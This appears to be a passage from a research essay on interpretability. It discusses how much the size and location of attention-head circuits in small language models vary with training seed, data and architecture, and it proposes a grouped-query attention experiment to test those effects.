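A difference between two designs is weak evidence that architecture matters if retraining one of them produces a difference just as large. In *The price of knowing how a network computes*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) examined ten Pythia-160M models that differ only in their seed. For indirect object identification, they replaced the outputs of a set of heads at the last token with the same heads' outputs from a prompt with a different answer. They called the set sufficient if the model then preferred that answer more than 90% of the time.

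| Heads in the smallest sufficient set found | Number of models |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 |
| 5 | 1 |

All ten models got between 91% and 99% of the prompts right. On the same task, Venkatesh needed one removal in each Qwen model and two to five in the Pythia models. Retraining a single design can therefore vary the results about as much as the gap between the families. He and colleagues tested sufficiency, while Venkatesh tested the damage from removals, so this comparison is a reason for caution rather than a refutation. The gap on shared facts is far larger, at 50 removals against one, and He and colleagues did not test factual recall in these ten models.

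Some of this variation comes from the 90% cut-off. If the best pair of heads succeeds on 91% of prompts in one model and 89% in another, the count rises from two to at least three even though the models are nearly the same. Venkatesh's 80% cut-off has the same weakness. Comparing whole damage curves would avoid it. But the cut-off cannot explain all of the variation, because the best single head succeeded on 99.4% of prompts in one Pythia model and 23.6% in another.

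The count also changes during training. In the run that He and colleagues followed most closely, accuracy stayed at 94% or higher from step 20,000 onwards, while the smallest set they found ranged from one to five heads. Two models compared at different stages of training could differ for this reason alone.

He and colleagues also compared GPT-2 small with five models that have the same architecture but share a different training recipe. GPT-2 small needed three heads and each of the others needed two. This is only weak evidence that the recipe matters, because if it made no difference and one of the six models happened to be the exception, there would still be a one in six chance that it was GPT-2 small.

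A head's location is also uncertain, especially in the middle layers of a model. For *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-style models in 26 configurations, with five or 50 seeds each. They matched each head with the one that had the most similar attention pattern in the same layer of another run. In one eight-layer model, the average similarity was about 1.0 in the first layer and 0.70 in the fifth. In models with eight or 12 layers, the least stable layer was usually between 40% and 80% of the way through.

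That range includes layer 12 of 24, where S and colleagues found all the induction heads in their latent-attention model. They trained this model only once.

Training choices affect this stability too. When Bali and colleagues replaced the Adam optimizer with AdamW, which applies weight decay differently, heads in the deeper models became more consistent between runs while perplexity barely changed. They also report that the residual stream is more stable than the heads, but they used different similarity measures for the two, so the size of that gap is hard to interpret.

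*Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) found that previous-token heads developed at similar times across seeds of the same model but in different positions. The positions varied even more between models. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) traced induction heads in small Pythia models to the training examples that promote them. Its interventions weakened some heads in the 160-million-parameter model and strengthened others, so data can redistribute a function without any change in architecture.

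Researchers could already measure seed variation across architectures. Bali and colleagues cite three model families, Parc-Pythia, Parc-Mamba and Parc-RWKV, with six seeds each.

### An experiment on grouped-query attention

A decisive test would be to train 12 models of about 1.3 billion parameters, because Venkatesh found the layer-0 bottleneck in Qwen2.5 at 1.5 billion parameters but not at 0.5 billion. Every model would have 16 query heads per layer. In half of the models, each query head would have its own keys and values, and in the other half, two KV heads would each serve eight query heads. Researchers would train both versions on two datasets, with the same tokenizer and three seeds for each combination of architecture and dataset.

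Allen-Zhu trained models of this size on 100 billion tokens. At the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, one run takes about 7.8 × 10²⁰ operations. That is about 540 hours on one H100 processor at 40% of its peak speed. All 12 runs would take about 6,500 processor-hours, which is within reach of a well-funded academic group.

To measure concentration, the researchers would remove query heads by replacing each head's output with its average. They would do this one head at a time and then in blocks of eight, using the same blocks in both versions and the other block in the same layer as a control. The explanations discussed so far predict different results.

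| Explanation | Predicted result |
|---|---|
| Sharing concentrates functions | The sharing version needs fewer query heads on both datasets |
| Venkatesh's result came from counting KV heads | Both versions need similar numbers of query heads, and removing a block of eight does similar damage in both |
| Training data concentrates functions | The number of heads changes with the dataset in both versions, but sharing makes no difference |
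| Sharing matters only with some data | The sharing version needs fewer heads on one dataset only |
| Chance | Seeds of the same version differ as much as the two versions do |

Researchers could use the same models to settle where recall happens. They would knock out early attention and early feed-forward layers in turn at the subject's last token, and measure how far the probability of the right answer falls. If sharing moves recall towards attention, the attention knockout should cause a larger drop in the sharing version on both datasets. If the data is responsible, the size of the drop should depend on the dataset instead.

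Sharing also removes parameters, about 176 million in a model with 24 layers and a residual stream of 2,048 numbers. A few extra runs with wider feed-forward layers would test whether the lower parameter count explains the result.

Three seeds per combination would be enough to detect only large effects. The counts in the ten Pythia-160M models have a standard deviation of about 1.2 heads. If other designs vary as much, a comparison on one dataset would need roughly three seeds per version to detect a difference of two heads, and about 11 to detect a difference of one.

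A first step that needs less compute could use those ten models as the multi-head half of the experiment. Pythia-160M has 12 heads per layer, so a version with two KV heads would have six query heads in each group, the same as Qwen2.5-1.5B. Researchers would need to train only this version, with Pythia's data and code. The comparison would test concentration on the name task, though the models are probably too small to develop the layer-0 bottleneck for facts.
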